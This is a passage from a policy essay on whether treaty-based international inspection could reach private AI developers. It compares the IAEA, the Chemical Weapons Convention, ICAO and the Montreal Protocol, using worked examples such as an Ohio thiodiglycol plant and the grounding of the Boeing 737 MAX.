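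Having a single buyer probably did more than government ownership to make restraint easier. The United States stopped making highly enriched uranium for weapons in 1964 and plutonium for weapons in the late 1980s. No company lost a market, because none had been allowed to sell warheads to anyone else, and the government could end production by placing no more orders. Non-federal customers supplied less than 1 percent of Sandia's funding in 2025. A frontier AI developer earns most of its revenue from customers other than the government, and they would still want better models after a government had agreed to a limit. The state would need a law to stop the sales, and shareholders and customers would lose from it and could lobby against it. Of the four features, the single buyer is the one whose absence most supports the private-leadership objection, although it supports the claim about will,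 not the claim about legal reach.

Under the 1946 Act, information about the design of weapons and the production of fissile material was secret from the moment anyone created it, whoever that person worked for. Officials therefore knew more than the public, and often more than most of the contractor's own staff. A frontier AI developer holds its own secrets, and the government may not know them, which makes national regulation harder. But military secrecy is also a reason why states have rarely let foreigners inspect warhead plants. AI developers' secrets are mainly commercial, at least while their most capable models remain products for sale, so secrecy may be less of an obstacle to foreign inspection.

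The Atomic Energy Commission told Congress in 1951 that its relationship with its contractors resembled that between an industrial company and its branch offices. The commission set the objectives and decided how each site fitted into the national programme, and the contractors managed the work. No American agency decides what a frontier AI developer should build next. Proposals for a national AI project would change that and move developers from the last column of the table towards the first.

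For now, a frontier developer is much more like the power company than like Sandia. The main difference between the developer and the power company is that the United States requires a licence to run a reactor but not to train a model, and a legislature could remove that difference.

### What the IAEA actually inspects

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was not set up to supervise the American or Soviet weapons programmes. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognises five nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) and does not require them to accept safeguards. The other parties must accept safeguards on all their nuclear material in peaceful use. IAEA inspectors therefore spend most of their time at power stations, fuel factories, research reactors and stores of spent fuel.

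Many of these belong to governments, as in South Korea, where a state-controlled company runs the reactors. Others belong to companies with private shareholders, as in Japan and Spain. The agency has the same right of access in both cases. In the European Union, a public body, the European Atomic Energy Community, formally owns the enriched uranium and plutonium in civil use, but the utilities that paid for the material have full rights to use it.

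Port Hope, on Lake Ontario, is a good example of a private plant under safeguards. A refinery there supplied uranium to the Manhattan Project, and the Canadian government expropriated the business in 1944. In 1988 the government merged it into a new company, Cameco, and later sold its shares. Cameco now trades on the Toronto and New York stock exchanges, and at Port Hope it converts uranium into forms that enrichment plants and fuel factories can use. An inspector from Vienna gets inside in the following way:

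1. Canada ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969 and concluded a safeguards agreement with the IAEA, which took effect in 1972. The agreement covers all peaceful nuclear material in Canada, whoever owns it.
2. Canadian law passes the duty on to companies. Cameco needs a licence from the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, and the commission's regulations oblige licence-holders to help Canada comply with its safeguards agreement.
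3. Cameco describes the plant: its layout, the route that uranium takes through it and the way staff measure it. The commission sends the description to the IAEA, which checks it on site.
4. Cameco records what enters and leaves, and periodically takes stock of everything in the plant. The commission forwards the accounts to Vienna.
5. The IAEA proposes inspectors, whom Canada may accept or reject. Those it accepts visit Port Hope, sometimes at short notice. They compare the company's books with the containers on the floor, weigh some of them, take samples and check seals.

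Inspections centre on a simple calculation. Inspectors add receipts to the opening stock, then subtract shipments and the closing stock. The remainder is called material unaccounted for. Suppose a plant starts the year with 1,000 tonnes of uranium, receives 10,000, ships 9,990 and ends with 1,008. It should have 1,010, so 2 tonnes are unaccounted for. In a plant of that size, small measurement errors could explain the gap. The inspectors compare it with the expected error and with 10 tonnes, the amount of natural uranium that the agency treats as roughly enough for one bomb after further processing.

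The IAEA would take up an unresolved discrepancy with Canada, not with Cameco. Its board could ultimately report Canada to the United Nations Security Council. The Canadian commission could suspend Cameco's licence, and prosecutors could take the company to court.

An AI treaty could apply to developers in the same way if governments licensed them, but inspectors could not use the same method of measurement. They can weigh uranium, but nobody has agreed on what they should count at a company that trains models. Even in the nuclear field, material accounting was not designed to detect the companies that sold equipment to secret weapons programmes.

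A more serious limit for AI is that Canada gave up nuclear weapons and had to accept inspections in return, whereas the United States and China, which have most of the frontier developers, are nuclear-weapon states. They let the IAEA inspect some civil plants under voluntary agreements. The American agreement, in force since 1980, allows the agency to choose from a list of eligible sites, and federal rules require private licence-holders to admit the inspectors. But the US government can remove sites from the list, and the agency has inspected only a few because its budget is limited. The United States can therefore use its laws to open private plants to international inspectors, but it has done so only on terms it can change.

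## How does the Chemical Weapons Convention reach private chemical plants?

The Chemical Weapons Convention applies the same ban and the same inspections to all 193 parties, including the United States and China, whereas the Non-Proliferation Treaty gives one class of powers lighter duties. Many of the plants that international inspectors visit under the convention belong to companies, which make dangerous materials for profit and sell mostly to customers other than the state. The convention is the best counterexample to the private-leadership objection because these companies are inspected under a treaty that none of them signed.

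### A ban on purposes

The OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* defines a chemical weapon by its intended use, because a ban on all toxic chemicals would have closed much of the chemical industry. Phosgene, for example, killed soldiers in the First World War and is now used to make common plastics. Under Article II, a toxic chemical or one of its precursors (the ingredients used to make it) counts as a weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and the type and quantity fit that purpose. Lawyers call this rule the general purpose criterion. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine and protection against chemical attack.

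The criterion covers substances that are not on the treaty's lists. In February 2026 five European governments concluded that the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny had died after poisoning with epibatidine, an unlisted frog toxin. The head of the OPCW, which oversees the treaty, replied that any toxic chemical used to kill or harm people is a chemical weapon, whatever its origin, and repeated this in the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026).

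Inspectors can't see intentions, so to help them decide which plants to visit, the treaty sorts the chemicals of most concern into three schedules. The OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025), a background paper for a UN conference, gives the criteria. Schedule 1 chemicals have little or no peaceful use. Schedule 2 chemicals have some, but companies don't make them in large commercial quantities. Schedule 3 chemicals have significant peaceful uses, and companies make them in bulk. Guidance from the UK government (2016) explains that inspectors also visit plants that produce large amounts of unlisted organic chemicals, because the equipment there is versatile.

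Each group has two annual tonnage thresholds. A state must declare a site above the first, and the OPCW may inspect a site above the second. The second is usually ten times the first, according to *Thresholds*, from India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention.

| Group | Example | State declares a site above | OPCW may inspect above | Inspections in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
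| Schedule 1 | Sarin | 100 grams, for research or medical production | Any declared site | 11 |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol | 1 kilogram to 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | 10 kilograms to 10 tonnes | 49 |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 10 |
| Other organic chemicals | Methanol | 200 tonnes, or 30 if the chemical contains phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 200 tonnes | 130 |

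### How the duty passes to the company

Article VI requires each party to ensure that people on its territory use toxic chemicals only for permitted purposes. It must also open the listed chemicals, and the plants that handle them, to verification. These duties apply to plants on the party's territory regardless of who owns them.

Article VII requires each party to prohibit people and companies on its territory from doing anything the treaty forbids the state to do, and to back the prohibition with criminal penalties. Each party must also apply these laws to its citizens abroad, but only to "natural persons", meaning human beings. The treaty therefore doesn't oblige the United States to prosecute an American company for what it does in another country, although that country would have to act if it was a party. Anyone worried that AI developers will move to permissive countries would want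 stronger wording in an AI treaty.

Each party also sets up a National Authority, an office that deals with the OPCW on its behalf. Britain's is in the energy ministry and collects information from about 350 organisations a year, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026). The 1996 Act requires companies, universities and individuals to supply that information and to let OPCW inspectors in. Making or keeping Schedule 1 chemicals generally also requires a licence, which 11 organisations received in 2025.

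Other governments have done less. The OPCW's background paper covers 24 states in the Middle East and North Africa. Fourteen had comprehensive laws to implement the treaty, five had partial ones and five had none. Two of the five without laws had never joined the treaty. The other three had promised that their companies would comply but had passed no law requiring them to.

### A thiodiglycol plant and its inspectors

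Thiodiglycol is a solvent for inks and dyes, and also a precursor of mustard gas. It belongs to part B of Schedule 2. Under the treaty's Verification Annex (relevant part in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*), a site must be declared if it made, processed or consumed more than 1 tonne of a part B chemical in any of the previous three calendar years, or expects to do so in the next one. The site is subject to inspection if the amount is more than 10 tonnes in any of those years, so a single year below that threshold doesn't exempt it.

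Suppose a private company in Ohio started 2025 with 2 tonnes of thiodiglycol and made another 60. It sold 45 tonnes to an ink manufacturer and turned 12 into a lubricant additive on site, which left 5 tonnes at the end of the year.

The company reports these figures to the US Commerce Department by the end of February 2026. The American government then has until 31 March, 90 days after the end of the year, to send its national declaration to the OPCW in The Hague. The entry for the Ohio site lists the company, the building, the plant's capacity, and how much thiodiglycol the site produced, consumed and exported, and for what purposes. A forecast for 2027 must reach the OPCW 60 days before that year begins. If the company decides next summer to run an extra batch, the government must declare it at least five days before production starts.

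A newly declared plant above the 10-tonne threshold receives its first inspection within a year. The inspectors judge how risky the site is from the toxicity of its chemicals, the amounts stored, the plant's capacity and how easily someone could convert the equipment to make weapons. They also draft a facility agreement, which sets how often inspectors will return and what they may do. This agreement is between the OPCW and the United States, and the company is not a party to it.

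For later visits, the OPCW must choose sites so that owners cannot predict the date. It gives the government at least 48 hours' notice before inspectors reach the plant. Inspectors may stay for up to 96 hours, or longer by agreement, and may make no more than two routine visits a year to a Schedule 2 site.

At the Ohio plant, inspectors would check that the company is making no Schedule 1 chemicals, that output matches the declaration and that nobody has diverted thiodiglycol to weapons. They can follow the pipes from the feed tanks to the reaction vessel, look at the outside of the vessel, examine the waste equipment and take samples. They also check the company's invoices and production logs, which should account for all the thiodiglycol except the 5 tonnes in stock. If the tanks had held only 2 tonnes at the end of the year, the company would have to explain the missing 3 tonnes.

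Companies worry about what else inspectors might learn, such as a cheaper way to run a reaction. The treaty addresses this through managed access, under which the government's escorts may remove papers, cover displays and switch off computers before the inspectors enter a sensitive area. The escorts can also limit a chemical test to checking whether a scheduled chemical is present. A guide from India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention lists protecting a plant's confidential information among its escort officers' duties.

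The Confidentiality Annex also requires each inspector to sign a secrecy agreement that lasts until five years after they leave the OPCW, and it limits inspection reports to facts relevant to compliance. But the OPCW isn't liable for damage if an inspector leaks a company's secret. The company would have to rely on the OPCW to discipline the inspector or lift their immunity from prosecution.

The inspectors finish with a debriefing at the plant. They complete a factual report within ten days and give it to the American government, which can add comments. The Director-General receives it within 30 days of the inspection. If the 3 tonnes were still missing, he would ask the government to clarify. If the answer did not satisfy him, he would inform the Executive Council of 41 member states. Only American authorities could fine or prosecute the company.

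### If an American company refuses entry

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled that federal workplace-safety inspectors need a warrant when an employer refuses to let them in. Congress followed that model in the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998. The government must first ask for the owner's consent, which the owner can withhold without giving a reason. For a routine inspection, officials can then ask a judge for an administrative warrant. They must show that the treaty makes the site subject to inspection and that it was selected under a general plan with neutral criteria, but they don't need evidence of wrongdoing.

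The rule is stricter for a challenge inspection, which one party can demand at short notice anywhere in another party's territory. If the owner objects, American officials need a criminal search warrant, which requires probable cause. The accusing state may have weak evidence, or good evidence that it won't reveal in court. A judge could then refuse the warrant, and the United States would violate the convention even though its government wanted to comply.

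Congress also allowed the president to refuse any inspection that might threaten national security, an exception that the treaty doesn't contain. The Senate insisted that samples taken in the United States be analyzed there. These provisions weaken the treaty, but they protect the government's freedom of action at least as much as the companies' rights. Inspections of American industry began only in 2000, three years after the treaty came into force, mainly because Congress and the executive were slow to produce the necessary law and regulations.

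### Why the industry agreed

By the late 1980s, chemical companies had reasons to want a treaty. Iraq had used chemical weapons, made with the help of materials from Western suppliers, against Iran and its own Kurdish population, and a West German firm, Imhausen-Chemie, had helped Libya build a weapons plant. Firms that had nothing to do with these sales risked sharing the blame, and could expect tighter export controls whether or not governments agreed on a ban. In September 1989, Australia hosted a meeting in Canberra of officials from more than 60 countries and industry representatives. The companies said they supported a ban and offered to help governments work out how to verify it.

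While the treaty was still in draft, governments also began staging trial inspections, some of them at working commercial plants. Companies could learn from these what a visit would disrupt and which secrets it might expose. Managed access and the cap on the length of visits show how much weight the negotiators gave to such concerns. The industry found the rules acceptable partly because it helped to write them, and a critic could fairly say that its involvement also made them less strict.

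The US Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main lobby in Washington, campaigned for ratification in 1997. By then the treaty had enough parties to take effect on 29 April, with or without the United States. Three years later, parties would no longer be allowed to trade Schedule 2 chemicals with non-parties, so if the Senate voted no, American companies would lose this trade with every country that had joined. The association estimated that up to $600 million a year in exports was at risk. The Senate approved the treaty on 24 April by 74 votes to 26.

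Because of the trade rule, once enough countries had joined the convention, companies in countries that stayed out had the most to lose. Companies usually fear the opposite, that a treaty will burden them but not their foreign rivals.

States can also reject inspections. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) notes that the United States rejected a verification scheme for the Biological Weapons Convention, partly on the grounds that it put proprietary information at risk. American officials also doubted that the scheme would catch cheats. Drug and biotechnology companies had been much less welcoming of inspections than the chemical industry, and the Biological Weapons Convention had no trade ban like the one in the Chemical Weapons Convention to change their minds.

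### How much of the business is at stake

The $600 million was about 1 percent of American chemical exports, then worth roughly $60 billion a year. The true share may have been lower, because the association was trying to alarm senators. British figures also suggest that few organisations handle large quantities of scheduled chemicals. In 2025, nine submitted annual declarations for Schedule 2 chemicals and none for Schedule 3, compared with 66 for unlisted organic chemicals. Another 253 reported smaller quantities or trade, because Britain also collects data below the treaty's thresholds. These figures count organisations rather than sales, but they are consistent with the treaty affecting a small part of a large industry.

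Even the companies the Convention regulates can usually continue their normal business. The Ohio plant may sell as much thiodiglycol for ink as its customers want, as long as it files its declarations and admits inspectors.

A cap on the capability of AI models would burden developers much more heavily, because it would restrict their main product. They seem unlikely to give such a treaty the kind of support that the chemical industry gave in Canberra, at least without a serious accident or strong public pressure.

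But an AI treaty need not start with a cap. Governments could require developers to report large training runs, admit inspectors and test whether a model helps people make weapons, but let them sell models that pass. This would be closer to what chemical companies accepted. It would still burden developers more than an annual return, because a failed test could delay a product that had taken a year to build.

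The trade rule would also be harder to copy in an AI treaty. A ban on selling advanced chips to non-parties could put heavy pressure on a country that imports them, but less on the United States, whose companies design most of them. Other countries could threaten to stop buying American AI services. That might lead American developers to lobby for ratification, if enough large markets joined the threat and stuck to it.

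### What inspections have caught and missed

The OPCW had carried out 4,891 industry inspections by the end of August 2025. It carried out 200 in all of 2025, in 39 countries, and planned 210 for 2026 and 241 for 2027. In March 2026 the Director-General warned that the 2026 plan might not be achievable, citing poor security, rising travel costs and restrictions in several countries.

Governments fairly often file their declarations late or incomplete. According to the OPCW (2025), 83 states had declared relevant activities for 2024 by the end of May 2025, and 69 of them had met the deadline for at least part of their declaration. The number of sites open to inspection worldwide has long been around 5,000. At 200 visits a year, the average site would be inspected about once every 25 years, although inspectors visit riskier sites more often. Inspectors visited three British industrial plants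 in 2025, and the British government reports no unresolved issues from any of those visits.

These clean results are encouraging, but they come from sites that governments chose to declare. A company or government that wanted to make weapons would probably do so elsewhere. The treaty addresses this with challenge inspections, which the accused state has no right to refuse, although three-quarters of the Executive Council can vote to stop one. No state had ever requested one when the OPCW wrote its background paper in October 2025. Governments may fear a false accusation, or retaliation against their own plants. Challenge inspections are also the power that would matter most against a secret AI data centre, so the chemical treaty offers no practical experience of using it.

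Syria is the treaty's best-known failure. It joined in 2013 and declared more than 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents, which other states helped to remove and destroy. Inspectors could never confirm that the declaration was complete, and they later found Syrian forces responsible for several chemical attacks. After the Assad government fell in December 2024, inspectors gained access to sites and documents that it had hidden. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session of the Conference* (2025) confirms that the old government deliberately left important parts of its programme out of its declaration.

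More than 100 sites may have been involved in Syria's chemical weapons programme. In January 2026 a team went to a military base near Aleppo to examine 75 undeclared gas cylinders, but Syrian officials told them on arrival that the cylinders were gone. They had reportedly ended up in a scrapyard. In June the new government added facilities, munitions and storage sites to Syria's declaration, according to the Syrian Network for Human Rights, but 19 of the 26 issues that inspectors had raised were still open at the end of the month. In July the OPCW's Executive Council nevertheless adopted a decision on restoring the rights Syria had lost in 2021, according to *OPCW Executive Council Adopts Draft Decision by Qatar to Reinstate Syria's Rights* (2026), from Qatar's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

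Syria's deception is a serious warning for any arms control treaty, but it is not a warning about private companies. If anything, state ownership made the weapons easier to hide, because the officials who should have reported them worked for the government that wanted to keep them.

The Convention's schedules are revised slowly, and that pace would be a particular problem for an AI treaty. The first change to the list of Schedule 1 chemicals took effect in June 2020, 23 years after the Convention came into force and two years after the nerve agent attack in Salisbury, England. The general purpose criterion had always covered the agent used there, but the rules on routine declarations had not. Negotiators of an AI treaty could also combine a broad ban with a list for inspectors, but they would need a much faster way to update the list, because a threshold for computing power or model capability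 could be out of date within a year or two.

### The OPCW and AI developers

AI models can already affect the OPCW's work by helping someone design or make a toxic chemical. In December 2024 the Director-General set up a temporary working group on AI, which had produced a report by March 2026. Sofi (2026) writes in *The World Has Arms Control Regimes, But AI Companies Are Not Answering* that the OPCW wants AI companies to engage with it but has no power over them. It can't make a developer in San Francisco submit its safety tests for outside review, disclose what its own testers found or consult the OPCW before releasing a model.

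AI developers have begun to hire their own weapons specialists. Anthropic advertised for a policy manager for chemical weapons and explosives, and OpenAI reportedly posted a similar job. Sofi compares these employees to treaty inspectors who answer to a company's board, and points out that the company could overrule them under commercial pressure. He proposes that companies be required to disclose weapons-related tests to an outside expert body, and that they set up formal channels with organisations such as the OPCW.

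Sofi is right about the OPCW's lack of authority, but it has no direct authority over chemical companies either. Its inspectors could enter the Ohio plant only because American law requires the company to admit them, and no treaty obliges states to pass such a law for AI models. The OPCW's AI programmes are also meant to help member states, not companies, understand the risks, according to its *Annual UNSG Report on Measures to Prevent Terrorists from Acquiring Weapons* (2026).

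Existing criminal law covers only part of the gap. Article VII obliges states to punish people and companies that help others make chemical weapons. A developer that knowingly did so could face prosecution in the United States, even though the Supreme Court narrowed the American statute in *Bond v. United States*. A developer would probably not be guilty if its model helped a stranger without the developer's knowledge. The law also does not require anyone to test whether a model can help people make chemical weapons.

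The parties could amend the convention to cover AI tools, but a single vote against an amendment can block it. A separate agreement among the few states with frontier developers would probably be quicker, and those states could still ask the OPCW's chemists to help design the tests.

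## Who owned the airlines, and how does ICAO govern them?

People who want a treaty on AI often point to the airlines, which are largely private and have flown under common international rules for about eighty years. But when governments signed the Chicago Convention in December 1944, many international airlines belonged to states or depended on their subsidies, and most of the big European ones passed to private shareholders only after 1985. Aviation therefore shows whether a treaty still works after governments sell the industry it covers, which the chemical treaty can't show.

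### Flag carriers in 1944

Parliament created BOAC, Britain's long-haul airline, as a public corporation in 1939. The French state held a minority stake in Air France until it nationalised the airline in 1945. KLM had mainly private owners before the war, but the Dutch government eventually took a majority stake after the airline ran short of money for new aircraft in the early 1950s (Cozmuta, 2024, *Airline privatisation in Europe and industry dynamics*). Aeroflot, one of the world's largest state airlines, operated outside the convention for a quarter of a century because the Soviet Union did not sign it and joined only in 1970.

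The United States is the only major country that has never had a state-owned airline, according to Statista's *State-Owned Airlines*. But the US government gave Pan American, the private company that in practice represented the country abroad, preferential access to routes and airmail business, much as European governments favoured the airlines they owned.

Some people had hoped for a far more ambitious treaty. Chesterman describes British and American campaigners who wanted international organisations to control aviation instead of governments, with an international air force to keep the peace. At Chicago, Australia and New Zealand proposed a jointly owned airline for the world's main routes. Article 55 still lets ICAO's Council study international ownership of such services. The other governments preferred to keep their airlines and airspace and agree on common technical rules.

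### The sales after 1985

A table in Cozmuta's thesis lists nine of Europe's ten largest international airlines in 1981 as wholly state-owned and the tenth, SAS, as half state-owned. The figures, which come from a Lufthansa staff newspaper, give the right general picture but are rough. They list Swissair as wholly state-owned, for example, although private investors owned most of it.

Singapore sold part of its airline in 1985. Britain sold all of British Airways in 1987, Japan sold all of Japan Airlines the same year, and Germany sold its last Lufthansa shares in 1997. Several governments wanted to reduce public borrowing, and growing competition made airlines less protected and riskier to own. The International Monetary Fund also required some countries, including Kenya and Pakistan, to sell their national airlines as a condition of support.

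The table shows the home government's share in each of five airlines. The 1981 figures for the three European airlines come from Cozmuta, and most of the figures for about 2008 come from ICAO's *List of Government-owned and Privatized Airlines*, an unofficial compilation.

| Airline | 1981 | About 2008 | Most recent |
|---|---|---|---|
| British Airways | 100% | None | None |
| Lufthansa | 100% | None | None |
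| Air France | 100% | 17.8% of the parent company | About 28% of the parent company |
| Air India | 100% | 100% | None (sold to the Tata group in 2022) |
| Turkish Airlines | Almost all | 46.4% | 49.1% |

State ownership is still common outside this group. The March 2026 version of Wikipedia's *List of government-owned airlines* lists state stakes of 86 percent in Vietnam Airlines and nearly 98 percent in TAP Air Portugal, though some of its entries may be out of date. Some states also own shares in foreign airlines. In 2020, state-owned Qatar Airways raised its stake in the parent company of British Airways to 25.1 percent, aeroTELEGRAPH reported.

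Governments have also bought airlines back. Malaysia renationalised its flag carrier in 2014, and Germany bought a fifth of Lufthansa during the pandemic and had sold it by 2022. None of these changes required an amendment to the Chicago Convention.

### Why the treaty survived the change of owners

The convention's rules do not depend on who owns an aircraft. Article 3 of the *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (United Nations Treaty Series, 1948) exempts "state aircraft", but defines them by their use in military, customs and police services. An Air France jet carrying tourists was a civil aircraft even when the French government owned the whole airline. Under Article 17, an aircraft has the nationality of the state that registers it. Article 79, on joint services, expressly allows the participating companies to be state-owned, partly state-owned or private. The American negotiators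 could hardly have accepted a treaty that covered only state airlines, because they had Pan American, a private airline, to consider.

After Britain sold British Airways, the airline's aircraft stayed on the British register, and the Civil Aviation Authority kept regulating the airline, as it had since the 1970s. Privatisation may have made regulation easier, because a government that owns an airline loses money when its inspectors ground a plane. That benefit is hard to measure, since flying became much safer over the same decades for other reasons, such as better engines and navigation.

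Governments did rewrite the commercial rules. The Chicago conference had failed to agree on routes and fares, so pairs of governments negotiated their own agreements, beginning with the United States and Britain in 1946. For decades the airlines set fares through their trade association, subject to government approval, and few routes had more than one airline from each country. The United States and later the European Union opened routes and fares to competition. But most of the agreements between pairs of countries kept a rule that nationals of an airline's home country must own and control it, although EU members now treat one another's investors as their own. A privatised airline therefore still has a home government that other governments can hold to its promises.

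### How a Japanese certificate works in Los Angeles

Suppose All Nippon Airways, a private Japanese company, flies a Boeing 787 from Tokyo to Los Angeles. Japan registers the aircraft, certifies that it is airworthy and licenses the pilots. Under a later ICAO standard, Japan must also certify that the airline is fit to operate. ICAO does not issue licenses, and it describes implementing its standards as a sovereign responsibility of each state's authorities.

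The airline needs American permission to run a scheduled service (Article 6). Article 33 obliges the United States to accept Japan's certificates for the aircraft and crew as long as Japan's requirements are at least as strict as ICAO's minimum standards, so it can't demand that the pilots pass American exams or that American engineers certify the plane again. American officials may search the plane when it lands and check its papers. Japan must ensure that the plane follows local flight rules wherever it goes.

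ICAO's Council of 36 member states adopts the standards by a two-thirds vote. A standard then takes effect within about three months, or longer if the Council decides, unless a majority of all the parties object. Changing the convention itself is much harder, because at least two-thirds of the parties must ratify an amendment. The negotiators put the technical detail in annexes, which allowed ICAO to keep up with jet engines and satellite navigation. An AI treaty would also need to update its thresholds quickly, and this procedure is a better model for that than the slow revision of the chemical schedules.

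This speed comes with a right to opt out. Under Article 38, a state that finds a standard impracticable, or wants a different rule, must notify ICAO, which informs all the other states. (Panama signed with a note that it regarded the annexes as recommendations only.) A state that opts out can lose some benefits of membership, because the others need not recognise certificates issued under weaker rules. If an aircraft falls short of an airworthiness standard, its certificate must list the failings, and it may enter another country only with that country's permission (Articles 39 and 40).

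The treaty's formal penalties have mattered much less. If two states can't settle a dispute about the convention, ICAO's Council decides it, and the loser can appeal. An airline that defies the final ruling can lose access to every party's airspace under Article 87, and a state in default can lose its vote under Article 88. ICAO's *Frequently Asked Questions* cites both articles in answer to whether states can sanction one another through the organisation. Both penalties apply only after a legal case between governments, so neither helps with an airline that has failed an inspection. Article 87 appears never to have been used. The Council first ruled on the merits of a dispute in 2025, in a case about the shooting down of a Malaysian airliner over Ukraine.

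### Who can shut an airline out

UN News' *5 things you should know about ICAO, the UN aviation agency* explains that ICAO can't police the skies or condemn an airline for poor safety. But it can audit governments. Since 1999 its auditors have checked whether each state has the laws, inspectors and procedures to supervise its own aviation industry, and ICAO publishes scores. It also publishes a warning when it finds a serious problem that a state has not fixed, though only states can act on the warning.

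The United States began rating foreign aviation regulators in the early 1990s, after a Colombian airliner ran out of fuel and crashed on Long Island. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) puts a country in Category 1 if its regulator meets ICAO's standards and in Category 2 if it doesn't. Airlines from a Category 2 country can keep their existing flights to the United States but can't add new ones.

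In May 2021 the FAA moved Mexico to Category 2 because it had found fault with the Mexican regulator, not with any particular airline. The downgrade still restricted Aeromexico, Volaris and VivaAerobus, all privately owned. They could not open new routes to the United States or use newly delivered aircraft on existing ones. Delta had to stop selling seats on Aeromexico's flights under its own flight numbers. American airlines could add flights as travel between the two countries recovered quickly from the pandemic, but their Mexican competitors could not. Mexico amended its aviation law in 2023, and the FAA restored the higher rating that September.

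The downgrade gave Mexico's airlines a commercial reason to want a stricter regulator at home, much as the chemical treaty's trade ban had given American chemical companies a reason to want ratification.

The European Union bans airlines directly. Since 2006 it has published a list of the airlines it bans, which sometimes includes every airline a country certifies. In 2007 it banned all Indonesian airlines, with no exemption for Garuda, which the Indonesian government owned. It lifted the ban on Garuda after two years and on the last of the others in 2018.

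These measures work because airlines badly want to serve the United States and the European Union. A ban by a small country would do an airline little harm. The system is also lopsided, since no foreign government has rated the FAA the way the FAA rates others. For most of ICAO's history, other regulators largely took the FAA's competence for granted.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

That trust failed with the Boeing 737 MAX. Under ICAO's rules, the state where a manufacturer designs an aircraft leads the certification of the design. The FAA approved the MAX in March 2017, and most other regulators relied heavily on its work. The FAA in turn relied on Boeing, whose employees did much of the certification work on the agency's behalf under a long-standing delegation system.

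Boeing had added software, known as MCAS, that could push the plane's nose down in response to a faulty reading from one sensor. A panel of American and foreign experts concluded in October 2019 that the FAA had not known enough about how MCAS worked to assess it properly. Boeing later admitted in a settlement with American prosecutors that two of its pilots had deceived the agency about the software.

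A Boeing 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people. The FAA told airlines to remind their pilots of an emergency procedure and let the model keep flying. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed, killing 157. China grounded the model the next day, and Singapore, Britain and the European Union were among those that followed on 12 March. The FAA still maintained that it had no basis for a grounding, but it grounded the model on 13 March, citing new evidence from the crash site and satellite data.

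The convention's duty to recognise certificates did not stop the other states, because Article 9 lets a state immediately restrict flights over its territory for public safety if it treats aircraft of all nationalities alike. A ban on one type of plane can meet that condition.

The certification failure was perhaps more serious than the better-known two-day gap between the Chinese and American groundings. A regulator can reasonably wait for data, although two similar crashes in five months were a strong reason for caution. But foreign regulators had missed the certification mistake too. They accepted the design in 2017 under mutual recognition, which spread the American mistake to dozens of countries. No foreign regulator grounded the plane after the first crash.

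The FAA had a conflict of interest even though Boeing was a private company, because Boeing is one of America's largest exporters and the agency depended on its engineers for information. A government would face much the same conflict with a leading AI developer, and its officials would probably know even less about the product than the FAA knew about MCAS. The right to refuse another state's certificate protects people only if somebody outside that state has the expertise to check it before an accident. After the crashes, the European regulator insisted on its own review of the MAX and cleared the plane in January 2021, two months after the FAA. China did not clear it until December 2021, perhaps partly because of its trade dispute with Washington.

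Some writers have proposed a version of the aviation system for AI, called jurisdictional certification. The Boeing 737 MAX case suggests that any such scheme should let foreign experts test an AI model themselves, at least when the developer is based in the state that certifies the model.

### Airlines that stay at home

China's state-owned manufacturer COMAC has built the C919, a competitor to the Boeing 737 MAX. China certified it in 2022. In 2025 the head of the European regulator expected his agency's approval to take another three to six years. Chinese airlines have flown the plane in the meantime, almost entirely within China.

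Russia is a harsher example. After its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Western sanctions ended the leases on hundreds of aircraft used by Russian airlines. Russia put many of them on its own register without the foreign owners' consent and let airlines fly them without valid foreign safety certificates. That April, the European Union added 21 Russian airlines to its safety list. Those airlines kept flying inside Russia and to countries that still accepted them.

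Exclusion works on airlines that want to fly abroad. The convention's own rules on airworthiness certificates and crew licences cover only aircraft "engaged in international navigation", so a purely domestic airline can largely escape them. A frontier developer training a model is in a similar position, because it can do all the training in Texas or Inner Mongolia, and foreign governments have no equivalent of airspace to close to it.

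Foreign governments can still ban the sale of a model in their markets, and the threat of losing European customers might change how an American developer tests its products. But a company with a large home market, or a state that wants a model for its own use, could accept the lost sales and keep training models.

A country that bans an unsafe AI model also gets much less protection than one that bans an unsafe aircraft. When Singapore closed its airspace to the MAX, no MAX could crash there. If Singapore banned an unsafe model, someone abroad could still use it to attack Singaporean computers. Aviation's method would suit rules about which models companies may sell across borders, but governments that want to limit training would need a promise from the developer's home state and a way to check that the state was keeping it.

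## How do ozone, shipping and telecommunications treaties bind private firms?

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited what companies made inside their own countries, even for customers at home, which the aviation treaty can't do. It covered chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that companies put in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, and that damage the ozone layer once they drift into the upper atmosphere. Shipping and radio treaties also work through duties on states. Each had to deal with a problem that people raise about AI. Shipowners can choose which country regulates them, and radio transmitters are cheap enough for almost anyone to own.

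### A national limit and company quotas

Article 2A of *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* requires each party to keep its yearly consumption of the main CFCs at or below its 1986 level, and sets a similar limit on production. The original text scheduled cuts of 20 percent from 1993 and 50 percent from 1998. Later changes replaced these with a nearly complete phase-out, by 1996 in rich countries and 2010 in poorer ones. Under the treaty, each government decides which companies must cut and by how much.

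The treaty defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports, so a government can work it out from the records of a few producers and traders, without counting refrigerators. Gas that a company destroys by an approved method, or uses up entirely in making other chemicals, doesn't count as production. The treaty also weights each gas by the harm it does to ozone, so a tonne of CFC-113 counts as 0.8 tonnes of CFC-12.

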